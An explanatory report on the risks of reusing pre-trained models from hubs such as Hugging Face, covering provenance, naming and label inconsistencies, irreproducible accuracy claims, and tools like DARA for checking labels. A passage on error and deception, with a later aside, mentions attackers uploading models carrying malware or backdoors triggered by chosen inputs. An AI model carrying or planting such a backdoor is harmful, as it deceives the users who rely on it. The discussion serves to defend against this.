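# Supply-chain risks of reusing pre-trained models: provenance, versions and inconsistent metadata

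## What a model package contains and how it reaches its users

A pre-trained model is a neural network that one party has trained and published for others to reuse. Engineers adapt existing models because doing so saves a great deal of money. Training Meta's language model Llama-2-70B, for example, took about 1.72 million hours on graphics processors (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *What do we know about Hugging Face?*). Publishers put their models on model hubs, sites that store and distribute them, of which Hugging Face is by far the largest. Users of these hubs download model packages, which are repositories containing a network's weights (the numbers learned in training) along with its configuration, documentation and other files.

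Developers make many model packages by altering a base model and publishing the result as a derived model, which others may then use as a base. This creates a supply chain much like the one that connects libraries in ordinary software. Users rely on uploaders to state what each model is, which version it is and where it came from, and hubs check little of this information.

### One download

Take an engineer who wants to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that Alibaba released in August 2026, on a single workstation. At full precision it needs about 56 GB of memory. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* is a compressed version from an account that republishes other makers' models, and the uploader's guide, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, puts the requirement for the four-bit files at 16 to 19 GB. One command fetches and starts it:

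`llama serve -hf unsloth/Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_M`

The command contains an account name, a package name and a label for the compression level. It doesn't include a revision, which identifies one saved state of the package, so the engineer gets whatever the package holds that day.

Users have only Unsloth's word that the file derives from Alibaba's model and that the declared licence, Apache 2.0, is correct. One of the package's tags is "qwen3_5", although its name contains "3.8". The newer model probably uses the older one's architecture, which would make the mismatch harmless, but a user has to guess or open the files to find out. Unsloth also states that it compressed the weights without further training and removed a module from the smallest files to save around 500 MB. It has published the importance matrix, the table of measurements that guided the compression. Outsiders can therefore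 test that part of the work, but they have to trust Unsloth about the rest. On 19 August Unsloth switched to a newer compression method but kept the package's name, so two engineers who ran the same command on the 18th and the 20th would probably have ended up with different files.

None of this suggests that Unsloth made a mistake. Users of Nari Labs' competing compressed copy, *Qwen3.8-27B-NariQ-GGUF*, are in much the same position. That copy declares the same licence but has different tags.

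### The files and their readers

The largest files in a package hold the weights, which only software reads. Many older packages store them in Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when the file loads. SafeTensors, a newer format, is safer, and Jones and colleagues found it widely adopted among derived models.

The configuration file, usually `config.json`, is a short text file that gives the type of network, the number of layers and their sizes. Loading software uses it to build an empty network, then fills in the weights. Tokenizer files hold the table that turns text into the numbers a language model takes as input. Some packages also include their own code, which runs on the user's machine. In the GGUF format that Unsloth uses, a single file can hold the weights, configuration and tokenizer.

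The model card is the documentation page, read mainly by people. Jones and colleagues list five sections that highly popular cards typically have: description, limitations, instructions for use, training, and evaluation. A structured header at the top of the card contains fields such as licence and base model, which the hub's software uses for search filters and page labels.

An error in the configuration file often makes loading fail, so somebody notices and reports it. But if the uploader enters the wrong base model or training data in the model card, the model still runs the same, and the mistake can go uncorrected for years.

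### Making one model from another

Developers make many derived models using one of four operations. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. It can change any of the weights but usually keeps the architecture. Adapter training leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. If the package contains only the adapter, the user must also download the right base model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which is how 56 GB became 16 to 19 GB in the case above. It can work without new training, but the rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training, for instance by averaging them.

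Developers also combine these operations. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* listing included a package from the account DavidAU with 1.73 million downloads. Its name begins with "Qwen3.8-27B-TURBO-Fable-Cold-Fusion", followed by eight more terms and then "GGUF". The start of the name indicates Alibaba's model and the end indicates the file format, but users depend on the uploader to explain how the original model was changed.

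A model can also descend from another without inheriting any of its weights. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model*, count as forms of descent both knowledge distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate an existing one, and the use of one model to label or generate training data for another. In both cases, the new model can inherit the old one's behaviour.

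### Who reviews an upload

The same 2022 study compared eight hubs, which its authors found through web searches and sorted by who may contribute.

| Hub | Type | Models in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Open | 60,904 |
| TensorFlow Hub | Gated | 1,273 |
| Model Zoo | Gated | 1,211 |
| NVIDIA NGC | Commercial | 450 |
| MATLAB Model Hub | Commercial | 60 |
| PyTorch Hub | Gated | 48 |
| ONNX Model Zoo | Gated | 11 |
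| Modelhub | Gated | 6 |

Anyone can upload a model to an open hub, and nobody reviews the uploader or the model beforehand. Access controls keep strangers from altering someone else's package. Staff at a gated hub check each model against the hub's criteria before accepting it, but they do not vet the uploader. A commercial hub accepts models only from its own staff, and those models must also meet its criteria.

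About 95% of the models in the table were on the only hub without prior review. Jiang and colleagues argue that gated and commercial hubs avoid many of its risks because fewer people can make a malicious change, but offer far fewer models. Their argument about risk is plausible, but it is an inference from the access rules, since they could not observe security practice inside those hubs. Checking a model against a hub's criteria is also different from checking where its weights came from.

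Hugging Face scanned packages for malware after upload, but the scanner was made for ordinary software and could not detect attacks specific to neural networks. Organisations could manage packages jointly, but any member with write permission could change all of the organisation's packages. A few maintainers each had access to hundreds of packages, so an attacker who stole one of their accounts could do a lot of damage.

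The hub's counter showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, about 52 times the 2022 figure. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news report on the hub's autumn statistics, reports more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The analyst firm Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google, which means that many developers start from a republished copy rather than the original.

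Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), which summarises the same summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% drew 99.2% of all downloads. At the hub's size in July, that 1.5% comes to roughly 44,000 packages. Reviewing those by hand would be a big job but is conceivable, whereas reviewing all three million packages is not feasible.

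The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Taha (2026) reported on 3 September in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. Nvidia says the platform has more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies, and promises to keep it open to every model builder and to rival hardware. Its announcement mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation but does not specifically commit to checking what uploaders declare. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. On 4 December the deal still needed regulatory approval, with closing planned for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). If the deal goes through,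 Nvidia will own both the largest open hub and NGC, a commercial one.

### How practitioners choose

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. The researchers approached the hub's most prolific uploaders, and participants had published between 4 and 2,500 models each. All rated their own deep-learning skill as intermediate or expert, and newcomers may well check models less than they do.

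They described similar routines. An engineer first decides whether an existing model could do the job, given the required inputs and outputs, speed, size and licence. The engineer then chooses an architecture and a package that implements it. All 12 preferred to take the package from a hub, because research code on GitHub takes longer to get working. Finally, the engineer downloads a few candidates, fine-tunes them, compares the results and deploys the best one.

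When listing candidates, most participants went by popularity, which they took as a sign that other people trust the model. Many picked models from large technology companies. Some looked at the training data, for example to check that it was in the right language, and one would pass over a better-scoring model if it had a "weird architecture". So until the engineer runs a test, the choice depends on what uploaders have declared and what other users have chosen.

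Popularity is a rather unreliable guide to choosing a model. Jones and colleagues examined the 15,000 most downloaded packages on Hugging Face and found only a weak correlation between a model's downloads and the number of models derived from it. About half of the top 1,000 changed from one snapshot to the next. Over four snapshots, 2,535 different packages appeared in that list, compared with 1,127 for NPM, the registry of JavaScript packages. A high download count on Hugging Face may therefore reflect a few months of attention, whereas for a software library it often reflects years of use. They also found that popular models have better documentation, but they measured quality partly by having ChatGPT check which of the five usual sections a model card contained, which doesn't test whether those sections are accurate.

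Ten of the 12 participants complained of missing attributes: datasets, licences, model details and robustness tests. One blamed the hub, which did not enforce any documentation. SpanBERT's large cased version, the ninth most downloaded model at the time, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

Nine people reported gaps between a model's claimed and actual performance. Two of them had followed the uploader's steps with the same data, and even the same hardware configuration, but did not get the claimed results. Published accuracy figures were similarly hard to reproduce in the 2022 study of hubs.

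Three of the 12 participants raised model risks, meaning threats to security and privacy as well as unethical uses. One worried about models trained with malicious intent, and gave the example of a chatbot built from a racist discussion forum. Another pointed out that it is hard to know what produced a model without training logs.

### What a record can establish

Writers on this subject often confuse a model's metadata with its lineage, and Unsloth's package helps show the difference. *Metadata* is any declared information about a model, such as its name, tags or licence, and the package has plenty of it. *Lineage* is the chain of base models from which a model descends. The package name and Unsloth's guide both list Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the parent.

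*Provenance* is a broader term for the full record of who made a model, from which models and data, and by what process. (In the interview study, Jiang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for lineage or traceability.) Unsloth supplies part of this record by describing its method and publishing the importance matrix, but it describes the texts used to compute that matrix only in general terms. A complete record would also have to cover Alibaba's training data, because a derived model's origins include those of its parent.

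*Integrity* means that files have not changed since a stated moment. The hub gives each saved state an identifier, so an engineer who records it can check for changes later. The command above does not specify a saved state. Intact files can still have any other defect, such as a false card or a hidden backdoor.

*Authorship* means who made the files. The name `unsloth` identifies the account that uploaded them. Hugging Face gives an organisation a badge if it shows that it controls a web domain, but in 2022 only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had one. The badge links an account to a domain but does not show who trained the weights. A cryptographic signature can link specific files to the holder of a key.

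### Error and deception

A false record can be a mistake or a deliberate deception, and the two may look the same. An uploader might copy a configuration file from a similar project, or replace the weights and forget to update the model card. An attacker might register a name one letter away from a famous one. Jiang and colleagues describe a subtler possibility. Each new architecture can be combined with datasets in ways nobody has yet published on the hub, and an attacker could upload one of these combinations while posing as a legitimate organisation. The model might carry malware inside its weights, or contain a backdoor that changes its behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In 2022 such abuse seemed rare compared with attacks on ordinary software, though the hub was then a fiftieth of its present size.

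Comparing a package's records with one another is a good way to catch careless uploaders, whose files tend to disagree. A competent attacker will make the files agree, so exposing an attack takes evidence that is harder to fake than text. Honest mistakes also help attackers. Jiang and colleagues observed in the 2022 study that a model behaving differently from its card is a warning sign when cards are thorough and accurate. When many cards are incomplete or wrong, users get used to such differences and stop investigating them.

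## Names and architecture labels that do not match the model

Unsloth's copy of Qwen3.8-27B is tagged "qwen3_5". This may or may not be a mistake, because publishers have no common rule for what an architecture label means.

Many uploaders put a model's architecture in the package name, as in `bert-base-uncased`. The configuration file also has two fields for it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from `bigjoedata/rockchatbot`, a package whose name does not indicate that it holds a GPT-2 network. Its `model_type` field contains "gpt2", the family of network. Its `architectures` field contains "GPT2LMHeadModel", a class (code that builds and runs one kind of network) in Hugging Face's Transformers library. "LMHead" refers to the output layers, which in this case predict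 the next piece of text. When a user loads the package, Transformers reads the configuration file to choose the class.

### Three readings of a label

The label "ResNet" on a model package refers to a well-known family of image-recognition networks, but it can be read in three ways. Read strictly, it means the network has exactly the layers, sizes and connections that the ResNet paper describes. Read more loosely, it means somebody started from that design and changed parts of it. An engineer may also read it only as the name of the software class that can load the weights and run them. These readings often agree, but a class usually accepts many settings, so it can build networks that appear in no paper.

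Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, define a naming inconsistency as a name that does not reflect the model's architecture or intended function. They count the labels in the configuration file as part of the name. Their definition can be read in more than one way, and the choice of reading matters a good deal for their main example, Meta's translation model `facebook/nllb-200-distilled-600M`.

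On that model's page, jiang784 pointed out in *Inconsistency between model name and the model architecture from config.json* that the package name contains "nllb" while the configuration file gives the model type as "m2m_100" and the class as "M2M100ForConditionalGeneration". The naming study's lead author has an email address that begins with "jiang784", so the post and the paper probably report the same observation. M2M100 is an older translation model. It covers 100 languages and 9,900 translation directions, according to Hugging Face's *m2m100 1.2B*.

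Jiang and colleagues explain that Meta chose a new name because the model had a new tokenizer, whereas most publishers on the hub change the name when the architecture changes. That is probably only part of the reason, because NLLB stands for "No Language Left Behind", according to Hugging Face's *NLLB*, which also describes the aim of a project covering more than 200 languages. The tokenizer is certainly distinct, though. It has its own class, and Hugging Face notes that since April 2023 it has marked each input sentence with the source language instead of the target language.

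The "m2m_100" label correctly describes the model's software. In the forum thread *AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained('facebook/nllb-200-1.3B') loads M2M100*, a user loaded the 600M package, printed the result and got a working M2M100 object with 12 encoder layers. The label is also correct if it means "based on M2M100". It is wrong only if it means an exact copy, because nllb has its own tokenizer and a matching input table of 256,206 entries.

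The package name is more likely to mislead. Hugging Face's documentation describes NLLB as a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. The 54-billion-parameter version has a configuration class for that design, documented in Hugging Face's *nllb moe*, but the 600M package loads as an ordinary M2M100 network. A user who looks up the family name may therefore expect a design that the smaller model doesn't have.

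Other labels are wrong. Nvidia published a speech recognition model, Parakeet, with `EncDecCTCModel` in its configuration instead of `EncDecRNNTModel`. The two classes turn audio into text by different methods, and users spent considerable effort debugging before they could load the model properly. Parakeet had about 15,000 downloads a month. Longformer, a language model for long documents, listed `BartModel` as its architecture until Hugging Face corrected it.

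Users noticed both errors when they loaded the models, but a wrong label can also cause a failure without an error message. If the label makes the software pick another family's tokenizer, the token IDs no longer match the rows of the model's input table, and the model may still run but output nonsense.

### Same name, different network

In 2022 engineers could also get image classifiers from "model zoos", collections that the makers of machine-learning frameworks maintained alongside their software. Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues examined whether models with the same name were alike across zoos in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They began with 11 zoos whose GitHub repositories had at least 3,000 stars and kept the four with the most models in common: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision Models and Keras Applications. They found 36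 image-classification architectures that at least two of the four offered.

These networks are old, and the zoos have had years to correct their packages, so the findings are historical. They are still informative because professional framework teams published the packages, and those teams presumably take more care than the average uploader to an open hub.

Montes and colleagues compared the accuracy figures that the zoos reported and did not rerun the models. The figures give top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's best guess is right) on ImageNet, a standard test with 50,000 validation images. Accuracy differed by more than 0.96 percentage points between zoos for 12 of the 35 architectures with such figures. The largest gap was 2.62 points, or about 1,310 images.

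Gaps this large can lead an engineer to choose the less accurate model. Keras reported 76.6% accuracy for ResNet V1 152, which has 152 layers, while Torchvision reported 78.31% for the same name. Torchvision's 101-layer version reached 77.37%, so an engineer who chose the deeper network from Keras for its accuracy would have done better with the shallower one from Torchvision. No zoo was preferable in general, since Torchvision had the highest figure for 48% of its models and the lowest for 41%.

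An accuracy gap doesn't prove that two networks differ. Training involves random choices, and Montes and colleagues cite earlier work in which those choices alone produced accuracy differences of up to 10.8%. The amount of computation is better evidence because it depends on the network and the size of its input, not on those choices. The researchers counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the sums and multiplications a network needs to process an image. For 8 of the 36 architectures, the version with the most FLOPs had over 10% more than the version with the fewest, and the largest difference was 131%. They call this measure latency, but a count of operations is only a rough guide to how long a user waits.

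The 131% difference comes from SqueezeNet 1.0. Torchvision's version needed 819.08 million FLOPs, 2.31 times as many as ONNX's. ONNX advertised SqueezeNet 1.1 as needing 2.4 times less computation than 1.0, yet its packages for the two versions had identical FLOP counts. Montes and colleagues concluded that ONNX had labeled 1.1 as 1.0. An engineer who switched from ONNX's 1.0 to its 1.1 would therefore have seen no speedup. Checking only the family name would not have caught the error, because both models are SqueezeNets.

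The next largest gaps were in TensorFlow Model Garden's three ResNet V2 models, which each needed over 85% more FLOPs than the version elsewhere that needed the fewest. The Model Garden used images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 78% more pixels than the 224 by 224 images in the ResNet V2 paper. The number of FLOPs this kind of network needs grows roughly with the number of pixels, so the input size accounts for most of the difference. The Model Garden stated the input size but didn't explain its effect on speed.

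For a few networks, Montes and colleagues also compared source code and layer diagrams with the original papers. Torchvision's AlexNet lacked the response normalisation layers in the AlexNet paper, and its first layer had 64 kernels, the small filters that scan the image, instead of 96. Torchvision's maintainers had a partial defence because they cited a different paper by the same first author, but according to Montes and colleagues, that paper contains no explicit description of a network. The ResNet V1 101 models from ONNX and Keras had convolutions on their shortcut connections, while those from Torchvision and the Model Garden did not. By the researchers' reading, these convolutions were introduced only in the ResNet V2 paper. They describe such departures for four networks but give no overall rate.

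Keras's ResNet V2 50 is the best case for arguing that a departure from the paper is not necessarily a defect. Its builders added pooling layers to some of the shortcuts and increased the stride of some convolutions. The result needed 3.49 billion FLOPs, against 4.12 billion for ONNX's version, and Keras reported 76% accuracy against ONNX's 75.81%. The accuracy difference is about 95 images in 50,000, well within what a second training run might change, so it is safer to conclude that Keras's version was about as accurate while using less computation.

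A product developer would probably welcome that change, but a researcher comparing a new method with the published ResNet V2 needs the published network, and can't tell from the name alone which one is in the package. Pooling layers and step sizes contain no learned numbers, so weights trained for one version might load into the other without an error and then give worse answers. Montes and colleagues concluded that zoos used famous names to mean "based on", while users were likely to assume that models with the same name were equal. A sentence of documentation would have cleared up most of the cases they found.

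### Claims about accuracy

Montes and colleagues accepted reported accuracy without testing it. In their 2022 study of hubs, Jiang and colleagues tested it for models on Hugging Face. They took performance claims from the structured headers of model cards, set up the test data and ran the models. Only 8 of 53 object-detection models and 4 of 26 image classifiers had a claim that the researchers could check, compared with 136 of 160 sentiment-analysis models, which judge whether a text is positive or negative.

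They report that they could not reproduce the documented performance of "a large number" of these models, but give no count and no threshold for failure. Some accuracy results differed from the documented figures by more than 5%, including results for models from large companies such as Meta. A well-known publisher therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's documented performance can be reproduced, but we can't calculate a failure rate from these results.

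The sentiment-analysis figure is also unusually high, so the 160 models behind it are probably not typical of the hub. In the interview study, Jiang and colleagues counted machine-readable performance claims across 63,182 packages and found them in at most 17% of the packages for any task. In a mixed group of 26,192 models, only 12 had one. Many uploaders gave results in ordinary text or referred readers to a research paper, with no assurance that the paper's results came from the same model.

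A claim can also fail to reproduce because the tester ran the model differently. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. The maintainers encountered it when they stopped relying on self-reported scores from model cards and built a collection of verified results. Models in the E5 family need "query:" or "passage:" in front of each text, while others need a different instruction or adapter for each task. Models in the BGE family did much worse than their makers reported until the maintainers added support for such prefixes and were able to reproduce the reported scores. Some of the failures in 2022 may therefore have come from gaps in the instructions rather than false claims, though a user who lacks the instructions gets the worse result in either case.

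Reporting seems to have become more common since then. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026. In a random sample of 200, 73% of model cards included evaluation numbers, compared with 49% of the top 100. These figures count results in any form, so they are not directly comparable with the count of machine-readable claims. Hugging Face's training software generated many of the cards automatically at the end of a run. The evaluation numbers describe only the run that the uploader chose to release, and no card in the study included how often the same recipe fails.

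Publishing more scores helps little if readers can't repeat the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, most of them from outside organisations. For 202 of them, the record lacked the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the limit on answer length, or both. Three organisations' scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. GPT-5 can't be downloaded, but developers comparing downloadable models have to work with the same kind of record.

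### What users want in a name

Because documentation is patchy, engineers get much of their information from package names. For example, the popular package `ast-finetuned-audioset-10-10-0.4593` is an Audio Spectrogram Transformer fine-tuned on the AudioSet collection, with steps of 10 in frequency and time and a score of 0.4593. Names in ordinary software registries, such as `requests` or `chalk`, contain far less information.

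For their naming study, Jiang and colleagues sent a survey to 2,213 people with paid or organisational accounts on Hugging Face and analysed 108 replies. About 70% of respondents had also published models, so the answers come mostly from people who choose names as well as read them. The researchers then took 14,296 names from an August 2023 snapshot, leaving out packages with 50 downloads or fewer, and used GPT-4 to sort the parts of each name into categories.

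| Element | Respondents who wanted it in a name | Names that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 63.9% | about 85% |
| Task | 52.8% | 32% |
| Version | 48.1% | 11% |
| Number of parameters | 42.6% | 12% |

Publishers nearly always include the architecture in model names and often leave out what the model is for. However, the percentages in the two columns measure different things, because respondents could select any number of items, whereas a publisher who includes everything makes the name very long.

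The survey also asked about whole names, and about 60% of respondents preferred a combination of design and purpose, as in `Llama-2-7b-chat-hf`. GPT-4 classified about 35% of real names as following that pattern and 59% as describing only the design. These figures probably exaggerate the gap between preference and practice. When the researchers checked GPT-4 against 200 names they had sorted by hand, it missed 27% of the combined names and put too many names in the design-only group. If its error rates were the same across all the names, the true shares would be closer to 44% and 50%.

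The mining study records what a package's name contains but not whether the name is accurate, so a package with "resnet" in its name counts as having an architecture label whatever network is inside. Even an honest publisher has little guidance, because users disagree about when a model should get a new architecture name. When asked which changes would justify one, 40% of respondents chose a different training procedure, 31% chose modified layers in the main body of the network, and 29% chose a new tokenizer. Neither Meta's choice of a new name for nllb nor any alternative had majority support.

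### Checking by hand

Fifty-two respondents described how they would spot a wrong name. Of these, 36 (69%) read the information that comes with the package, such as the model card and the configuration file, and compare it with the name. Twenty-four (46%) inspect the model itself by listing its layers, running it on examples or watching how much memory it uses. Eleven (21%) look at outside sources such as papers, forums and issue reports. These habits are self-reported, and respondents may check less often in practice.

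Reading the files takes little effort but can mislead. One respondent called the configuration metadata "the ultimate source of truth", but for Parakeet the configuration contained the mistake. Checking nllb the same way turns up a mismatch, even though the package loads and runs as intended.

Inspecting the model gives better evidence but takes a download and some skill. An engineer who lists the layers of Torchvision's AlexNet will find the 64 kernels, but will recognize the mismatch only if they know the paper has 96. Memory use would probably not reveal the larger steps in Keras's ResNet V2 50. ONNX's mislabelled SqueezeNet would run and classify images normally, so a user would have to count its operations or compare it with another zoo's copy to notice the error.

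Often the configuration file is unavailable. Ajibode and colleagues looked for one in 515,480 task-tagged Hugging Face models from a January 2025 snapshot and could retrieve it for 61.9%. The rest had no file in the usual place, or were private or deleted. These models averaged 665 downloads, compared with 2,272 for models with a retrievable file, so the gap affects users less than the 38.1% share suggests.

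Software can often infer missing information about a model from its configuration file. Ajibode and colleagues built SemFin, a tool that predicts the model type from the package's tags and which settings appear in the file. It was correct 97.7% of the time. Because SemFin learns from labels that uploaders entered, this score measures how well it predicts the label an uploader would normally write, and it may repeat mistakes that uploaders share. It also doesn't use the weights. DARA, a classifier from Jiang and colleagues' naming study, uses the layers of the loaded network instead.

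## Checking labels against the model itself

Listing a network's layers by hand only helps an engineer who already knows what the layers should be. DARA (DNN Architecture Assessment, where DNN means deep neural network) removes the need for that knowledge by comparing the package with thousands of others. It comes from the naming study, which Jiang, Cheung and colleagues also released in 2024 as *Naming Practices of Pre-Trained Models in Hugging Face*.

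### How DARA works

DARA loads a model and runs it once on a dummy input to find out which layer passes its result to which. The input is a fixed text for language models and random numbers for image and audio models. The run is necessary because in PyTorch, the most common framework on the hub, those connections are only established while the network is running. TensorFlow and ONNX files can contain the whole graph of connections, so DARA reads it from them directly.

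DARA then sorts the layers by hash, a number that is always the same for the same data, so it always lists a given network's layers in the same order. It computes the hashes starting from the end of the network. Each earlier layer's hash combines that layer's description with the sum of the hashes of the layers it feeds.

Next, DARA counts pairs of connected layers and individual layers with their settings. In one version of Salesforce's image-and-text model BLIP-2, for example, a LayerNorm layer feeds a Linear layer 259 times, and 128 of the Linear layers have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Every pair or setting that occurs in the collection gets its own position in a vector, which had 4,304 positions for the 4,108 packages in the study.

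Finally, a classifier learns to predict labels from these features, treating the uploaders' labels as correct. The labels for model type and architecture class come from the configuration file, and the task label comes from tags on the model card. DARA flags a package when a predicted label differs from the declared one.

A toy network with four layers in a row (Linear, ReLU, Linear, ReLU) shows what the features contain. Each Linear layer uses learned weights to turn eight numbers into eight new ones, and each ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The last ReLU feeds no other layer, so its hash depends only on its own description and might be 31. Each earlier layer's hash combines its own description with the hash of the layer it feeds. Working backward, the second Linear layer could be 88, the first ReLU 17 and the first Linear layer 52. Sorted by hash, the order is first ReLU,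 last ReLU, first Linear, second Linear. Every copy of the network will produce this order, though data flows through the layers in a different one.

| Feature | Count |
|---|---|
| Input feeds Linear | 1 |
| Linear feeds ReLU | 2 |
| ReLU feeds Linear | 1 |
| ReLU feeds output | 1 |
| Linear layer with 8 inputs and 8 outputs | 2 |

The pair counts come from the connections, so they don't depend on the sorting, but the order matters for classifiers that take the layers as a sequence. If the second Linear layer had 16 outputs instead of 8, the pair counts would stay the same and the last row would split into two rows with a count of one each. Retraining the network on different data wouldn't change the table, because the table contains none of the learned numbers.

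### How well it predicts labels

Jiang and colleagues aimed for 30 packages from each of 219 architecture classes. Four classes, including the language model Bloom, were too large to load. Another 2,212 packages failed because the dummy input didn't suit them, the configuration file was missing, or the package included custom code that the researchers couldn't fully trust. That left 4,108 packages from 184 classes, covering 81 model types and 22 tasks. Even excluding the oversized classes, DARA could not check about 35% of the packages. These included the packages with untrusted code, which a user would particularly want to check.

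The researchers compared several classifiers. The simplest is a small network that uses the counts. A convolutional network (CNN) detects local patterns in the sequence of layer names. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, RoBERTa and Longformer, on those sequences. The table gives average accuracy over five rounds of testing on packages held out from training.

| Classifier | Model type | Architecture class | Task | Time per prediction |
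|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair counts only | 95.7% | 62.2% | 72.3% | 0.19 ms |
| Pair and setting counts | 98.8% | 63.7% | 71.8% | 0.19 ms |
| CNN | 92.1% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 0.56 ms |
| RoBERTa | 99.0% | 71.5% | 74.5% | 8.43 ms |
| Longformer | 99.0% | 71.6% | 76.3% | 51.60 ms |

Extra training on layer sequences raised Longformer's accuracy for architecture class to 72.0%, the best result for that label. For model type, the language models do only slightly better than counting pairs and settings, which takes a fraction of the time. These times exclude loading and tracing the model, which take up most of the total time.

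Most of DARA's mistakes involve models that are nearly the same. It confuses the speech models UniSpeech and wav2vec2, which share an implementation. It also confuses language models for question answering with models that classify whole texts or single words, because these often differ only in their last layers. A question-answering model typically gives two scores for each piece of text, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. A model that sorts words into two classes also gives two, so the two models are hard to distinguish by their layer counts.

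Jiang and colleagues decided in advance that the method would look worth developing for a hub if it reached 75% accuracy. Its accuracy was well above that level for model type, below it for architecture class, and close to it for task.

### Whether a disagreement reveals an error

DARA checks a pre-trained model's (PTM's) labels against its weight file because people write labels by hand and make mistakes, while the weight file is, in the researchers' words, "the incontrovertible fact beneath the PTM's name." It assumes that a network's structure determines its correct label and that a classifier can learn the connection from existing packages. If all this holds, a label that differs from the classifier's prediction is probably wrong.

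DARA doesn't examine the weight file independently of the configuration file it is meant to check. In a typical PyTorch package, the weight file contains arrays of numbers with names and shapes, but no record of how the layers connect. The connections come from the software class that the configuration file selects. If an uploader labels a Longformer model as BART and the loading software follows the label, it builds a BART network, and DARA then traces that network and finds nothing wrong. If the weights don't fit, loading may fail, and the user learns of the problem without DARA. Some packages in the study failed to load because they had no configuration file, which confirms that DARA depends on it.

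This weakens the 99.0% result in particular. The model type helps select the code that builds the network, so DARA may partly be recognising that code. A task tag on a model card has little influence on how the network is built, so it is a more independent check, but DARA predicts it correctly only about three times in four. ONNX files avoid this problem because they contain their own graph. For PyTorch packages, a better check would compare the names and shapes of the stored arrays with those the declared class expects. Weight fingerprints go further and compare the learned weights.

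The assumption that structure determines the label is also only partly true. UniSpeech and wav2vec2 have different names for reasons that don't appear in their layers, and many engineers in the naming survey would give a model a new architecture name even if only its training had changed. Jiang and colleagues began with a longer list of possible factors, including the tokenizer, the training procedure and the dataset. They kept only layer connections and settings, partly because the hub has little information about training.

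In the paper's main example, Meta's nllb model loads as the M2M100 network that its configuration file names, so DARA's result would presumably match the file and trigger no warning. The mismatch is between the network and the package name, which DARA doesn't check.

DARA's training labels, like SemFin's, come from uploaders and may be wrong. A few scattered mistakes do little harm because the classifier follows the majority. But if most uploaders of a model make the same mistake, the classifier learns it and flags the few labels that are right. DARA therefore detects labels that depart from common practice, which are errors only where common practice is correct.

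The accuracy figures measure how often DARA agreed with uploaders' labels, not how well it finds wrong ones. A classifier with 100% accuracy would have flagged nothing. Testing error detection would require packages with known or deliberately planted mistakes, and a count of how many DARA caught. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Nobody knows how many labels are wrong, but we can estimate what share of DARA's warnings would be false at a given error rate. Suppose 1 in 100 model-type labels is wrong, and DARA identifies the true type 99% of the time. Among 10,000 packages, it would flag about 99 of the 100 wrong labels. It would also flag about 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, so half the warnings would be false. If only 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, about 91% would be false. For architecture class, which DARA identifies with 72% accuracy, over 96% of warnings would be false if 1 label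 in 100 is wrong, and most would be false at any plausible error rate.

New models make this problem worse because, unless someone retrains it, DARA can only assign the 81 model types in its training data. Those types span all fields, while Ajibode and colleagues found 990 types among language models on Hugging Face. DARA will mislabel a package of any type it wasn't trained on, and flag it even if the uploader's label was correct. A test of DARA on 1,901 more recent packages, with up to 70 billion parameters, measured how long loading and tracing took, not whether the predictions were correct.

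Jiang and colleagues call DARA a proof of concept and suggest using it for warnings that don't block an upload. Such warnings seem about right for model type, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of an honest uploader's time, while a correct one might save users hours of debugging. They also suggest DARA could help expose backdoors hidden in a network's structure, but they did not test this. A backdoor hidden in the learned weights would not change the layer counts that DARA uses.

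### Filling in missing fields

DARA needs a declared label to compare with its prediction, but labels are often missing. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models with a configuration file and found no licence for 188,976 of them (59.6%). For 167,089 (52.7%), they could not identify the reuse method, their term for how a model was made from its parent, for instance by fine-tuning or quantization. Their tool, SemFin, predicts the licence, reuse method, task and software library as well as the model type.

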